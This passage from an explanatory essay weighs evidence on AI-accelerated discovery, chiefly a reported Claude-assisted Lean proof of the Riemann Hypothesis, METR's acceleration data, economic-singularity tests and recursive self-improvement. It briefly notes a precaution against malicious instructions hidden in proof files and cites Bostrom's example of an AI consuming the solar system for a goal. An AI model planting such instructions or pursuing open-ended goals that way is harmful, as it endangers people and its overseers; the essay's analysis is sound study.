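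The other option is to randomise the researchers. A company planning to give a few research groups early access to a new system could choose them by lottery, then have judges assess every group's results without knowing which groups had access. Some groups that lose the lottery will use AI anyway, but the organisers can correct for this. If access raises the share of groups using such systems from 40 to 90 per cent, and results arrive two months earlier on average, the average gain for groups that used AI because of the lottery is 2/0.5, or four months. This assumes that winning the lottery affects the results only through the use of AI.

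A trial of researchers could still exaggerate AI's effect on discovery as a whole. If two groups are pursuing the same result and the one with AI finishes a week earlier, the judges will record a success for that group and a failure for the other, even though AI brought the result forward by only a week. To avoid this, the organisers could let the slower groups continue and record when they finish.

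## All the checks applied to one case: the Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and misses the true count by 38,262 (Freedom Bunker, *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?*, 2026). Mathematicians could check this by counting, but they had no proof that the formula stays so accurate for larger numbers. If the hypothesis is true, the formula misses the number of primes up to x by less than √x × ln x/(8π) for every x above 2,657. When x is a trillion, that limit is about 1.1 million.

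Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function. For s greater than 1, this is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all those other points have a real part of ½. The generalised hypothesis is the corresponding claim about Dirichlet L-functions, a family of similar functions that help to count the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ….

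On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a four-page note on his website, saying that he and Claude had proved both. He released 175,187 files of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. The code runs to about 17 million lines, probably more than people had ever written in the language. The note also mentions a written version of over 250,000 pages, but IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge later apologised for a joke about that number, so it's best not to rely on the figure.

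Anthropic's shares had started trading the day before. Alpöge, who works there, called the timing "horrible" and said the cynical explanation was false. The company's interest is a reason to be careful with his account of what Claude contributed, but not to doubt the proof, because anyone can run the checkers.

### What the checkers established

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and proof of the classical hypothesis are correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems.) They used four criteria that Kevin Buzzard had published eight days before the release, so nobody could have chosen them to suit this proof.

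The statement is usually the weak point of a machine-written Lean proof, but here people had written it beforehand. Loeffler and Stoll added the zeta function and a formal version of the hypothesis to Mathlib, as they describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). They also used their definitions to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a result about primes in sequences like the one above. A badly wrong definition would probably have made that proof fail. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement. This is much better evidence than the AI readers' verdict on Anthropic's complexity proof.

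The communities also ran several proof checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is sound. The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof that can't run code, in case someone had hidden malicious instructions in the original files.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all the files compile, that the theorems assume only Lean's three standard axioms, and that Lean's kernel and an independent one called nanoda found no errors. Although he used Claude Code to run these checks, ordinary programs produced the verdicts, and he published the scripts so that others could repeat the work.

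Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of similar checks. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that con-leche accepted the proof in just over three minutes and nanoda in about 28. Five files hit the step limit in a third checker, then passed once Sutherland raised it.

The communities' certificate covers only the classical hypothesis. Alpöge's library has five main theorems, including the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, and Rubinstein and Sutherland both checked all five. Rubinstein also explained in writing why the formal statements mean what they should. So the generalised proof has passed the same kinds of checking program, but fewer people have publicly vouched for its statement. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) points out that the checks don't extend to wider classes of functions. Alpöge expects to settle a still broader version "with more time".

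On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5 per cent of the original length. A second edition, meant to be more readable, has about 300,000 lines. By the next day the short edition had passed six kernels in Rubinstein's tests, and Sutherland reached the same verdict. It rewrites the original argument, so it isn't an independent proof. But it shows that most of the 17 million lines were unnecessary, so their number is little guide to how deep the argument is.

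Nobody fully understands the proof yet. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with help from Claude and AI systems from two other companies. It reduces the Riemann Hypothesis to one main inequality, and that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Alpöge's own outline hasn't helped experts much. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes one expert who wrote, "It reads like it was written by an insane person," and who takes the claim seriously only because of the Lean code.

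The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, gave its latest position on 4 December. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the announcement that a proof "had been found and formally verified" a moment of enormous historic significance, but says the path to rigorous human understanding will be arduous. It defends the slow evaluation process and the principle that acceptance should come from understanding. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that it had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize, and that its rules came from "a pre-AI era". Those rules require a two-year wait, which begins only when a proof appears in an approved outlet.

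### Who had the ideas

Alpöge wrote that he had been planning for this problem since he was a student. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement for function fields, a simpler setting that resembles the whole numbers. Stepanov's method limits how many points can have some property by constructing a polynomial that is zero many times over at each of them. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats, so if the degree is 1,000 and each point counts as 50 zeros, there are at most 20 points.

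Mathematicians use derivatives to show that a zero repeats, but derivatives have no direct equivalent for whole numbers. The new proof instead uses a chain of "theta lifts". A theta lift turns a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another kind, and each lift in the chain takes the place of a repeated zero. The chain has about √X lifts, where X is the size of the sum over primes that the proof has to bound. If X is a million, the chain has about a thousand lifts.

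The timeline in the note begins on 6 October with "Stepanov determinant". By 20 October Alpöge and Claude were studying the distribution of primes and trying various methods. They combined several of the methods on 15 November, and the entry for 16 November is just "GRH", the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge says he steered the work towards the right setting and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

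Accounts of the note disagree about who contributed the most important step. According to Freedom Bunker, Claude supplied the chain of theta lifts, which Alpöge expects to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* says that Alpöge found the chain and Claude worked out how long it had to be. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) also credits Claude only with suggesting the length. Choosing the length could still have been the decisive idea if nobody else would have thought of using so many lifts, but it is a smaller contribution than inventing the substitute for Stepanov's derivatives.

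The note is weak evidence on this point. Alpöge says Claude compiled the timeline. In a footnote he admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, which he took from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". The public logs from Sutherland and Rubinstein record only how people checked the proof, not how Alpöge and Claude found it. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* notes that the published documents don't explain how someone with a Claude subscription could reproduce the discovery. Alpöge also used an internal version of the model. The full transcripts from those six weeks would show whether the chain first appeared in his messages or in Claude's output.

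Outside experts give Alpöge more credit than the "finish line" quotation suggests. Steven Strogatz of Cornell compared Alpöge and the AI to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse", in a newspaper report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces. Quanta Magazine also wrote that the result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the human's expertise. By contrast, the person in charge of the August result on zeta zeros, by Claude (2026), supplied encouragement but no mathematics. On Google DeepMind's scale, the Riemann proof would be a C4, a landmark result from a collaboration, and not an A4.

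David Holmes, a mathematician at Leiden University, told Quanta that an author traditionally has the idea, writes the text, takes responsibility for mistakes and can answer questions about the work. Alpöge has taken responsibility, but he can't yet answer every question about the argument. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author doesn't fully understand. This is a reasonable complaint about scholarly standards, though publishing the code at once let other people verify it within a day.

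### How new the ideas are

The theorem is certainly new to the world, since an earlier proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics could hardly have gone unnoticed. The novelty of the method is harder to judge. In March, Terence Tao had said that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

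Mathematicians' first impressions fit a new connection better. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) summarises Tao's view that the code draws on much of the Langlands program, a large network of conjectured links between number theory and highly symmetric functions. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument uses most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thinks a correct and understood proof would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone".

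None of these experts had been able to study a readable proof. Understanding AI concludes that no one can yet say whether the proof contains ideas that will help in other areas. Rubinstein's guide now lists the published results that the Lean code uses, which should make it easier to separate the old parts from the new. Even if every ingredient was already in print, the combination could still be original, as it was in the unit distance proof.

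### Failed attempts and the human draft

Little information is available about failures beyond Claude's 650 unsuccessful ideas in August. Alpöge's timeline suggests that some of the autumn attempts failed too, but there seems to be no public figure for how many, or for the computing power used. We therefore can't calculate a success rate or a cost, though Epoch AI could do so for GPT-6 Astra on the Erdős problems.

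The missing count matters less here than it did for OpenAI's list of ten advances, because nobody could have picked this problem from thousands after seeing which ones the model solved. Only six Millennium Prize Problems were open at the start of 2026. If Anthropic had tried them all and announced only this proof, it would have hidden five failures, and one success in six would still be extraordinary. Thousands of failed attempts at the Riemann Hypothesis itself would make the proof more expensive but no less of an achievement.

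A rival human proof appeared a few hours after Alpöge's, and it offers some evidence of how long people would have taken. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked for almost 12 years on a proof of the generalised hypothesis for Hecke functions, a wider family that includes the Dirichlet functions. He didn't use AI, partly because he feared that a model might use his ideas without crediting him. Conrad, his former doctoral supervisor, had been reading the draft for months, and they planned to work on it for about another year before showing it to more specialists. After Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted the 940-page draft on his blog.

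Conrad initially called the proof credible and without major gaps. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models, and that he took no position on whether the strategy was correct. The draft was also unfinished. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that on page 522 Masullo had left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. On 29 November, Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, still described it as incomplete, with gaps in the logic. So the draft doesn't show that people had already proved the hypothesis or were a year away from doing so.

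Even so, it greatly affects the estimate. Suppose that without AI Masullo had some chance of finishing a correct proof within two years, and that if his approach failed, the chance of a proof within n years followed the earlier rule, n/(50 + n), which gives a median wait of 50 years. If his chance was 20 per cent, the overall median wait was about 30 years, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 30/80 = 0.5. If his chance was 60 per cent, the median was under two years. Whether mathematicians can repair the draft is therefore the most useful thing to find out about the counterfactual. They would have to do it without borrowing from Claude's proof, and preferably without AI, which will be difficult now.

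The 50 years is only a guess. The hypothesis had been open for 167 years, so the median wait would be another 167 if people had always put in the same effort, but they clearly hadn't. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* says many experts spent little time on the problem because they saw no clear path to a solution. There has therefore been less failed work than the problem's fame suggests, and a promising new approach might have attracted enough people to solve it fairly quickly.

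If only Claude had been missing, the delay might have been short, because OpenAI's systems were evidently making progress on the same problem. On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that only keeps the zeros a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can occur. However, in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford calls the full proof a "very big leap forward" from there and "several orders of magnitude more shocking". Alpöge's timeline also starts on 6 October, which may be a coincidence, or OpenAI's result may have encouraged him to try.

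Forecasters hadn't expected any of this so soon. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of accurate predictions, gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

### How far one proof should change your mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could be catastrophic, had perhaps the most alarmed reaction. He called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and said people had named it in advance. He compared the announcement to a private company saying it had made a million tons of enriched uranium. It helps that people named the test beforehand, because that means Yudkowsky didn't choose it after seeing the result.

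But a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by AI would be a good warning of a singularity only if it were unlikely to happen without one. Understanding AI describes the possibility that the kind of intelligence needed for the proof doesn't generalise far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding. We might then have models that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Lean's exact feedback, which most other work lacks, could explain the gap.

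The same article cites Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI turns the solar system into computing hardware to prove the hypothesis. Bostrom used the example to show the danger of giving a powerful machine an open-ended goal, not to estimate how powerful a machine must be to find a proof, so it tells us little about what this proof implies.

Bayes' rule makes the disagreement more precise. Let S be the claim that a singularity is under way in Good's sense, an intelligence explosion. Let E be the event that someone proved the Riemann Hypothesis with AI in 2026. The rule is

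odds of S after E = odds of S before E × P(E if S is true)/P(E if S is false).

The last term is the likelihood ratio. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose you gave S a probability of 10 per cent before the announcement, so the odds were 1 to 9. You think the proof had a 45 per cent chance of appearing if a singularity was under way and a 25 per cent chance if it wasn't. The ratio is 45/25, or 1.8. The new odds are 1.8 to 9, which is 1 to 5, so the probability rises to about 17 per cent.

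| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 1.8 | 1.8% | 17% | 64% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 36% | 83% |
| 20 | 17% | 69% | 95% |

Someone who starts at 10 per cent needs a ratio of 9 to reach even odds. Yudkowsky's canary comparison suggests a high ratio, at least for the claim that AI is dangerously advanced, which isn't quite the same as S. If the skill is narrow, companies that train their models heavily on checkable mathematics could well have produced this proof without a singularity, so the ratio is close to 1.

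How surprising the proof was doesn't determine the ratio. Suppose you gave the proof only a 10 per cent chance overall, as the superforecasters did with their broader question, and also gave S a 10 per cent chance. You might have given the proof a 16.7 per cent chance if S was true and a 9.3 per cent chance if it was false. Those numbers have a weighted average of 10 per cent and a ratio of 1.8, so the proof would raise your probability of S only from 10 to 17 per cent.

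Details about the proof can change the ratio. If mathematicians repair Masullo's draft without help from AI, that would suggest the problem was within reach of existing methods. You might then raise the chance of an AI-assisted proof without a singularity from 25 to 35 per cent. If you left the other figure at 45 per cent, the ratio would fall to about 1.3 and the posterior to 12.5 per cent. The ratio would also fall if the transcripts show that Alpöge supplied the chain of theta lifts, since less of the result would depend on what the machine can do alone. If they show that Claude chose the whole approach and he only approved it, the ratio should probably rise.

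The famous proofs from the autumn overlap as evidence, so updating on each one separately would also be a mistake. If you did, three results with a ratio of 1.8 each would multiply to 5.8 and raise your estimate from 10 to 39 per cent. The proofs of Navier–Stokes, the Riemann Hypothesis and Valiant's conjecture all came from systems that are very good at mathematics, and Lean could check each argument. Once you know such systems exist, another proof of the same kind is fairly likely whether or not a singularity has begun, so the second and third results should change your estimate much less than the first.

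## Measure whether discovery as a whole has sped up

AI systems could produce a famous proof every week without making discovery any faster. If a field used to produce ten important results a year, and now AI produces six and people produce four, the list of AI's feats grows but the field's output hasn't changed. If researchers work twice as fast with AI and nobody mentions it, output doubles but the list doesn't grow. A better test than listing AI's feats is to count all results of one kind over many years, whoever produced them, and see whether the trend changes.

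### Choosing a series, a date and a comparison

The series needs consistent records from before and after AI systems became useful, and enough events to distinguish a real change from chance. If problems on a list are solved at an average rate of two a year, as on Ben Green's, five or more will be solved in about one year in 19 by chance alone, so a real doubling could take years to detect.

The starting date matters because anyone who looks for a turning point after seeing the data will probably find one. It's safer to fix the date in advance or let a statistical rule choose it. When Epoch AI tested whether AI capabilities had accelerated, it compared a straight line with several curves and with a line that could bend once. It allowed the bend only if the improvement in fit outweighed a penalty for the extra parameters.

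The right comparison is with the earlier trend rather than the earlier level, because a series that has grown by 10 per cent a year for decades reaches a new high every year without accelerating. It also helps to find a related series that would stay flat if the extra results were trivial.

### What METR found

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, applied this approach in August 2026 in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, treating January 2026 as the possible turning point. It found that discovery had sped up sharply in software vulnerabilities and probably in mathematics, but found no clear sign of a speedup in algorithm optimisation.

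A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use. The table gives the number of vulnerabilities disclosed in cURL (a tool for transferring data), OpenSSL (an encryption library), the Firefox browser and Microsoft's products. The fourth column converts the 2026 count to a yearly rate.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 rate relative to 2025 | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
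| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

The last column shows why it's better to count all flaws, not just those credited to AI. Without the credited ones, Firefox would still have had 305 in seven months, compared with 210 in all of 2025. Either people used AI without saying so, or they searched harder for other reasons.

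Large numbers of AI-reported flaws were apparently still arriving in the autumn. Willison (2026) writes that version 19 of the database PostgreSQL came out two months later than usual, mainly because its developers had so many of these reports to deal with.

The evidence from mathematics is weaker. By August, AI had helped to settle three entries on the well-known lists of open problems that METR examined: the Jacobian conjecture, one of Green's problems and half of another. A list of 78 problems in computational geometry shows no acceleration. People had solved 13 of them by 2010 and have solved only four since, none with credit to AI. The number of solutions to Erdős problems rises in 2026, but METR had to guess the solutions' dates from the papers that Thomas Bloom's site cites, and Bloom warns against using his site this way. The number also rises in 2024, and METR can't explain why.

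METR doesn't seem to have updated these series since August, so the series leave out the autumn's proofs. Adding them would change the Millennium Prize list most. People solved one of its seven problems in 26 years, and since September AI-assisted proofs of two more have passed Lean's checks, though the Clay Mathematics Institute has accepted neither. Luck is a poor explanation for that increase. But companies aim their systems at famous problems, so these lists probably exaggerate the change in mathematics as a whole. The Riemann Hypothesis is on the Millennium Prize, Hilbert and Smale lists, so a single proof would raise three of METR's series.

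AI agents gathered and analysed all of METR's data. METR's researchers audited the work but expect that mistakes remain. A few mistakes could hardly produce an elevenfold rise in OpenSSL's flaws, but a single wrong date could matter on a list with one or two solutions a year.

For optimisation, METR collected seven series:

| Series | What people are improving | Recent progress | Credited to AI |
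|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | Time to train a small language model | Regular records since September 2025 | Five contributions |
| CIFAR-10 | Time to train an image classifier | Two recent gains, neither unusually large | Both, one of them disputed |
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | One 0.6% speed improvement |
| MIPLIB | Best known answers to standard optimisation problems | Busiest in late 2019 and early 2020 | None stated |
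| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial program for such problems | 0.6% in 2025, after 13.1% in 2024 | None |
| Hutter Prize | Compression of a fixed sample of Wikipedia | No record since October 2023 | None |
| Matrix multiplication | Proven limit on the steps needed for very large matrices | Last improved in 2024 | None |

The last three provide little evidence about 2026, because Gurobi's release for that year wasn't yet in the data and the other two often go years without a new record. So the finding of no clear acceleration depends mostly on the first four.

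### The optimisation puzzle

The finding is still surprising, because companies keep announcing that AI has made their software faster. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic scorer tests each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. In 2025 AlphaEvolve made an important piece of Gemini's training software 23 per cent faster. That shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent, which implies that this piece took up only about 5 per cent of the training time. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) report in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs, which recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing power. These gains are worth a lot of money to Google, but they would be hard to see on a graph of overall progress.

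Other researchers have claimed records on single problems. In January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported advances on all five optimisation problems they tried, at very little cost. In one, a calculation used in the protein-folding program AlphaFold ran more than 15 per cent faster than the best human version. Experts on that task said the method resembled the best human ones but was "executed better". METR's researchers would have expected such tools to speed up optimisation a lot, and don't know why that hasn't happened.

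The nanoGPT speedrun is the most useful series for studying this, because its public record lists each improvement separately. Contestants train a small language model to a fixed standard on fixed hardware as fast as they can. Since May 2024, 77 records have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes, a factor of about 32. One human idea, a training method called Muon, cut the time by 21 per cent, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. Cunningham and Shetty give figures for two of the AI contributions, about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent. One replaced slow loops with calls to a faster library, and the other merged two operations on the chip.

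On a logarithmic scale, where every halving of the time counts equally, Muon accounts for about 7 per cent of all the progress and the two AI contributions together for 0.6 per cent. This comparison slightly favours Muon, because it arrived when the program took half an hour and was much easier to improve. Some of the steady progress since September 2025 may also be due to uncredited AI.

METR suggests four possible reasons why AI has sped up some fields more than others.

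- **Spending.** People have paid for a great deal of AI searching for vulnerabilities. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million in free use of its Mythos Preview model for finding and fixing them. This probably explains part of the difference, but people have spent heavily on nanoGPT too. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek joked that, given how little has come of it, "we have at least a few nights of good sleep ahead".
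- **Difficulty.** In several tests, agents found superficial speed-ups but no new algorithms. One of the largest, a factor of 142, came from replacing ordinary Python code with a standard mathematical library. Nobody has left a shortcut like that in Stockfish, which people have been improving for over a decade.
- **Secrecy.** AI companies have good reasons to hide better training methods. After METR examined Anthropic's internal data this autumn, it concluded that the company was improving its models nearly twice as fast as before, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, as METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic also limited how much Claude Fable 5 would help with frontier model development, which may have held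 back public work on training. Secrecy can't explain Stockfish, though, because AI companies have little reason to hide a better chess program.
- **Data quality.** Poor records can hide an acceleration. But an outside group tests every development version of Stockfish in 20,000 games on the same machine, which is far better data than the guessed dates of the Erdős solutions. The best records show no acceleration, so this explanation seems the weakest.

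Difficulty therefore looks like the best explanation for the public series, though secrecy is a serious possibility for AI training. Researchers could separate the effects of spending and difficulty by giving the same agents equal budgets in each field.

The difference also comes partly from how people count. Every new flaw, however trivial, adds one to the number of vulnerabilities. An optimisation counts only if it beats the record, so a hundred agents that find the same 1 per cent improvement add 1 per cent between them. It is therefore easier to raise the number of vulnerabilities by spending more than it is to improve a record.

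### Output and value

A steeper slope can also mean that people are producing more without discovering more of value. Mathematicians posted an average of 368 combinatorics papers a month to the preprint server arXiv in 2025. They posted 377 in January 2026 and 743 in July, a real break from the earlier rate. But AI makes papers faster to write, and METR says that the number of submissions clearly can't be used to measure discoveries. To find out whether mathematics has gained as much as the increase in papers would imply, someone would have to compare random samples from both years without knowing which year each paper came from.

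A vulnerability's severity rating gives some idea of how valuable it was to find. Seven of cURL's nine flaws in 2025 were in the lowest category, as were 22 of the 36 in the first half of 2026, so the number of more serious flaws rose from two to 14. AI received credit for 15 of the 36, but only three of those 15 were among the more serious ones.

Another test is whether attackers use the flaws. The security company VulnCheck found that the number of reported vulnerabilities rose by 45 per cent in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number known to be exploited rose by 10 per cent. Many of the new flaws may matter little, or developers may be fixing them before attackers reach them, which would make the extra discoveries very valuable. It's too early to tell, because attackers often exploit flaws months or years after disclosure.

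Software development gives the clearest comparison between activity and finished work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and matched those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40 per cent. The cumulative gain was 140 per cent with interactive agents and 180 per cent with autonomous agents. But the same developers started only 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases, according to MIT Sloan. App marketplaces gained a moderate number of new apps, and total usage didn't rise.

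Demirer and colleagues think that human work, such as reviewing and testing, has become the bottleneck. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose finished software depends equally on an amount of coding c, which AI can increase, and an amount of human work h. With an elasticity of 0.25, a standard formula for output is

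output = (½c⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3).

If c and h both start at 1, output is 1. Raising c by 180 per cent, to 2.8, raises output by only 24 per cent. Even unlimited coding would raise it by only 26 per cent, because the human work stays the same. The equal weights are invented, but the example shows how a large gain in one task can become a modest gain in the finished product.

### Clearing a backlog

Even when the extra results are valuable, the acceleration might not last. When a new system arrives, it can quickly solve the problems that were always within its reach, and then it has to wait for new ones. Cunningham and Shetty compare this to a robot picking apples from the lower part of a tree. In their model,

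apples remaining = λe^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ)e^(−hH),

where λ is the share of apples that the robot can reach, H and A are the amounts spent on people and robots, and h and a are how fast each finds apples. The first term is the low apples, which both can pick. The second is the high ones, which only people can pick. However much we spend on robots, the second term doesn't shrink.

Suppose a field has 1,000 open problems, and people solve 2 per cent of those still open each year. Then an AI system arrives that can solve 200 of the 1,000, and each year it solves half of whichever of those 200 are still open.

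| | Before AI | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 20 | 118 | 66 | 40 | 27 | 21 | 17 |

After one year, discovery seems to have sped up almost sixfold. By the sixth year, the field solves slightly fewer problems a year than it would have without AI, because the system has already solved many that people would have solved later. Overall, the field has a one-time gain of well over 100 extra solved problems.

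METR's vulnerability series covered only seven or so months of 2026, so it would look much the same in both cases. Later data could tell them apart in several ways:

- **The rate between model releases.** If people keep using the same model with the same budget and its finds become rarer, it is clearing a backlog. New models now arrive so often that this may be hard to see, because several short jumps in a row look like a smooth rise.
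- **The age of the flaws.** cURL's developers can usually work out when a flaw entered the code. If most of the flaws found in 2026 are many years old, the number should fall once the old code is clean. It would then depend on how many flaws programmers, or their AI tools, add.
- **The difficulty of what gets solved.** A backlog of easy problems runs out, and then the list of solutions should stop growing until a stronger model arrives.
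- **The size of successive jumps.** If each new model solves more previously unreachable problems than the one before, the acceleration can last even though every model has its own limit.

Terence Tao described the early Erdős solutions as a backlog of this kind. By spring 2026 AI had helped with about fifty problems, and he said it had been very good at "knocking off the easiest". Later results don't fit a small stock of easy problems. By late October, a quarter of the hard conjectures on Bloom's shortlist had solutions, and nobody thought the Riemann Hypothesis was within easy reach. The backlog could still be larger than people assumed. Perhaps many famous problems needed only a combination of known methods that no one person had mastered, in which case progress will slow when those problems run out. A few more model releases should make it much clearer whether this is right.

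### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

If discovery has sped up in ways that matter to most people, the effect should eventually appear in the economy. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus defined an economic singularity as a boundary after which growth accelerates sharply because improvements in computing and AI spread through the economy ever faster. He concluded that it wasn't near, and published a final version of the paper in 2021.

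The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists his six tests and tracks three. The table adds the latest American figures where they exist.

| What should happen near a singularity | Latest evidence |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | No reliable regular estimate |
| Productivity growth rises | 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, against an average of 2.2% a year since late 2019 |
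| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | Workers' share is at a record low |
| Capital grows faster than output | Investment is rising fast, but the lab thinks this ratio could eventually fall instead |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Rising, though computing equipment's share is only back to its level of the early 2000s |
| More productivity growth is missing from official statistics | No regular estimate |

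Productivity is the most direct test, and so far the US economy has not passed it. Output per hour grew at an annualised rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). But quarterly figures are volatile, as Mutikani notes in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*, and growth over the whole year was slightly below the average since late 2019. That average is higher than the 1.5 per cent of 2007 to 2019, but most of the improvement came before agent systems worked well.

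Some economists do see AI's effects in economic data. Fortune (2026) quotes Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who noticed in February that output in computing and communications had risen while employment fell, and concluded that AI was making "a large contribution to productivity growth". He could be right about that industry even if the whole economy has not accelerated.

The economy does best on the income-share test. Pay and benefits fell to 49.6 per cent of national income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers get less than half. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that corporate profits reached a record share. But capital's share has long been rising,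 and many things other than AI can raise profits.

The Stanford lab's own ratings need the same caution, because its method is a reasonable way to track a slow transformation but doesn't test for acceleration. In July it rated two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence of transformation, four as mild and six as neutral. The two strong ones are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. To rate an indicator, the lab simulates how it would have moved if it had stayed around its 2010 level, and calls the evidence strong if the recent figure is higher than 95 per cent of the simulations. An indicator that has kept rising at its old pace since 2010 can therefore get the top rating, and the lab says that both strong indicators are continuing their historical trends.

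Investment has changed much more abruptly. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were about double that. They argue that the companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. The spending is good evidence that the companies expect a boom, but railway and telecoms companies also spent enormous sums on booms that disappointed investors.

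Nordhaus thought the key question was how easily information can replace other inputs. In models like his, growth can keep accelerating only if the elasticity of substitution is above 1, because otherwise the scarce inputs limit growth. The figure for software developers is 0.25, far below that threshold, even though AI is unusually useful in their industry. That figure applies to tools that still needed people to review and release their work, so it will be important to see whether it rises as agents take over those tasks.

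## Test whether AI is speeding up its own improvement

Whether a singularity has begun in I. J. Good's sense depends more on this test than on any famous proof. The intelligence explosion he predicted happens only if each improvement leads to at least as much further improvement, and a machine could be an excellent designer without meeting that condition. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

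The phrase "recursive self-improvement" doesn't help much here because people use it to mean different things. METR (2026) notes that some people, including Elon Musk, use it for any feedback from AI to better AI. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, while Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use it only for full autonomy. A company could hand all of its research to AI and still see progress slow down if good ideas became harder to find faster than the AI improved. It might also see runaway progress while people still did some of the work.

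### The simplest model

Suppose people improve an AI system by one unit, and the better system causes k further units of improvement by helping with research. Those k units cause k² more, and so on. If k is below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k).

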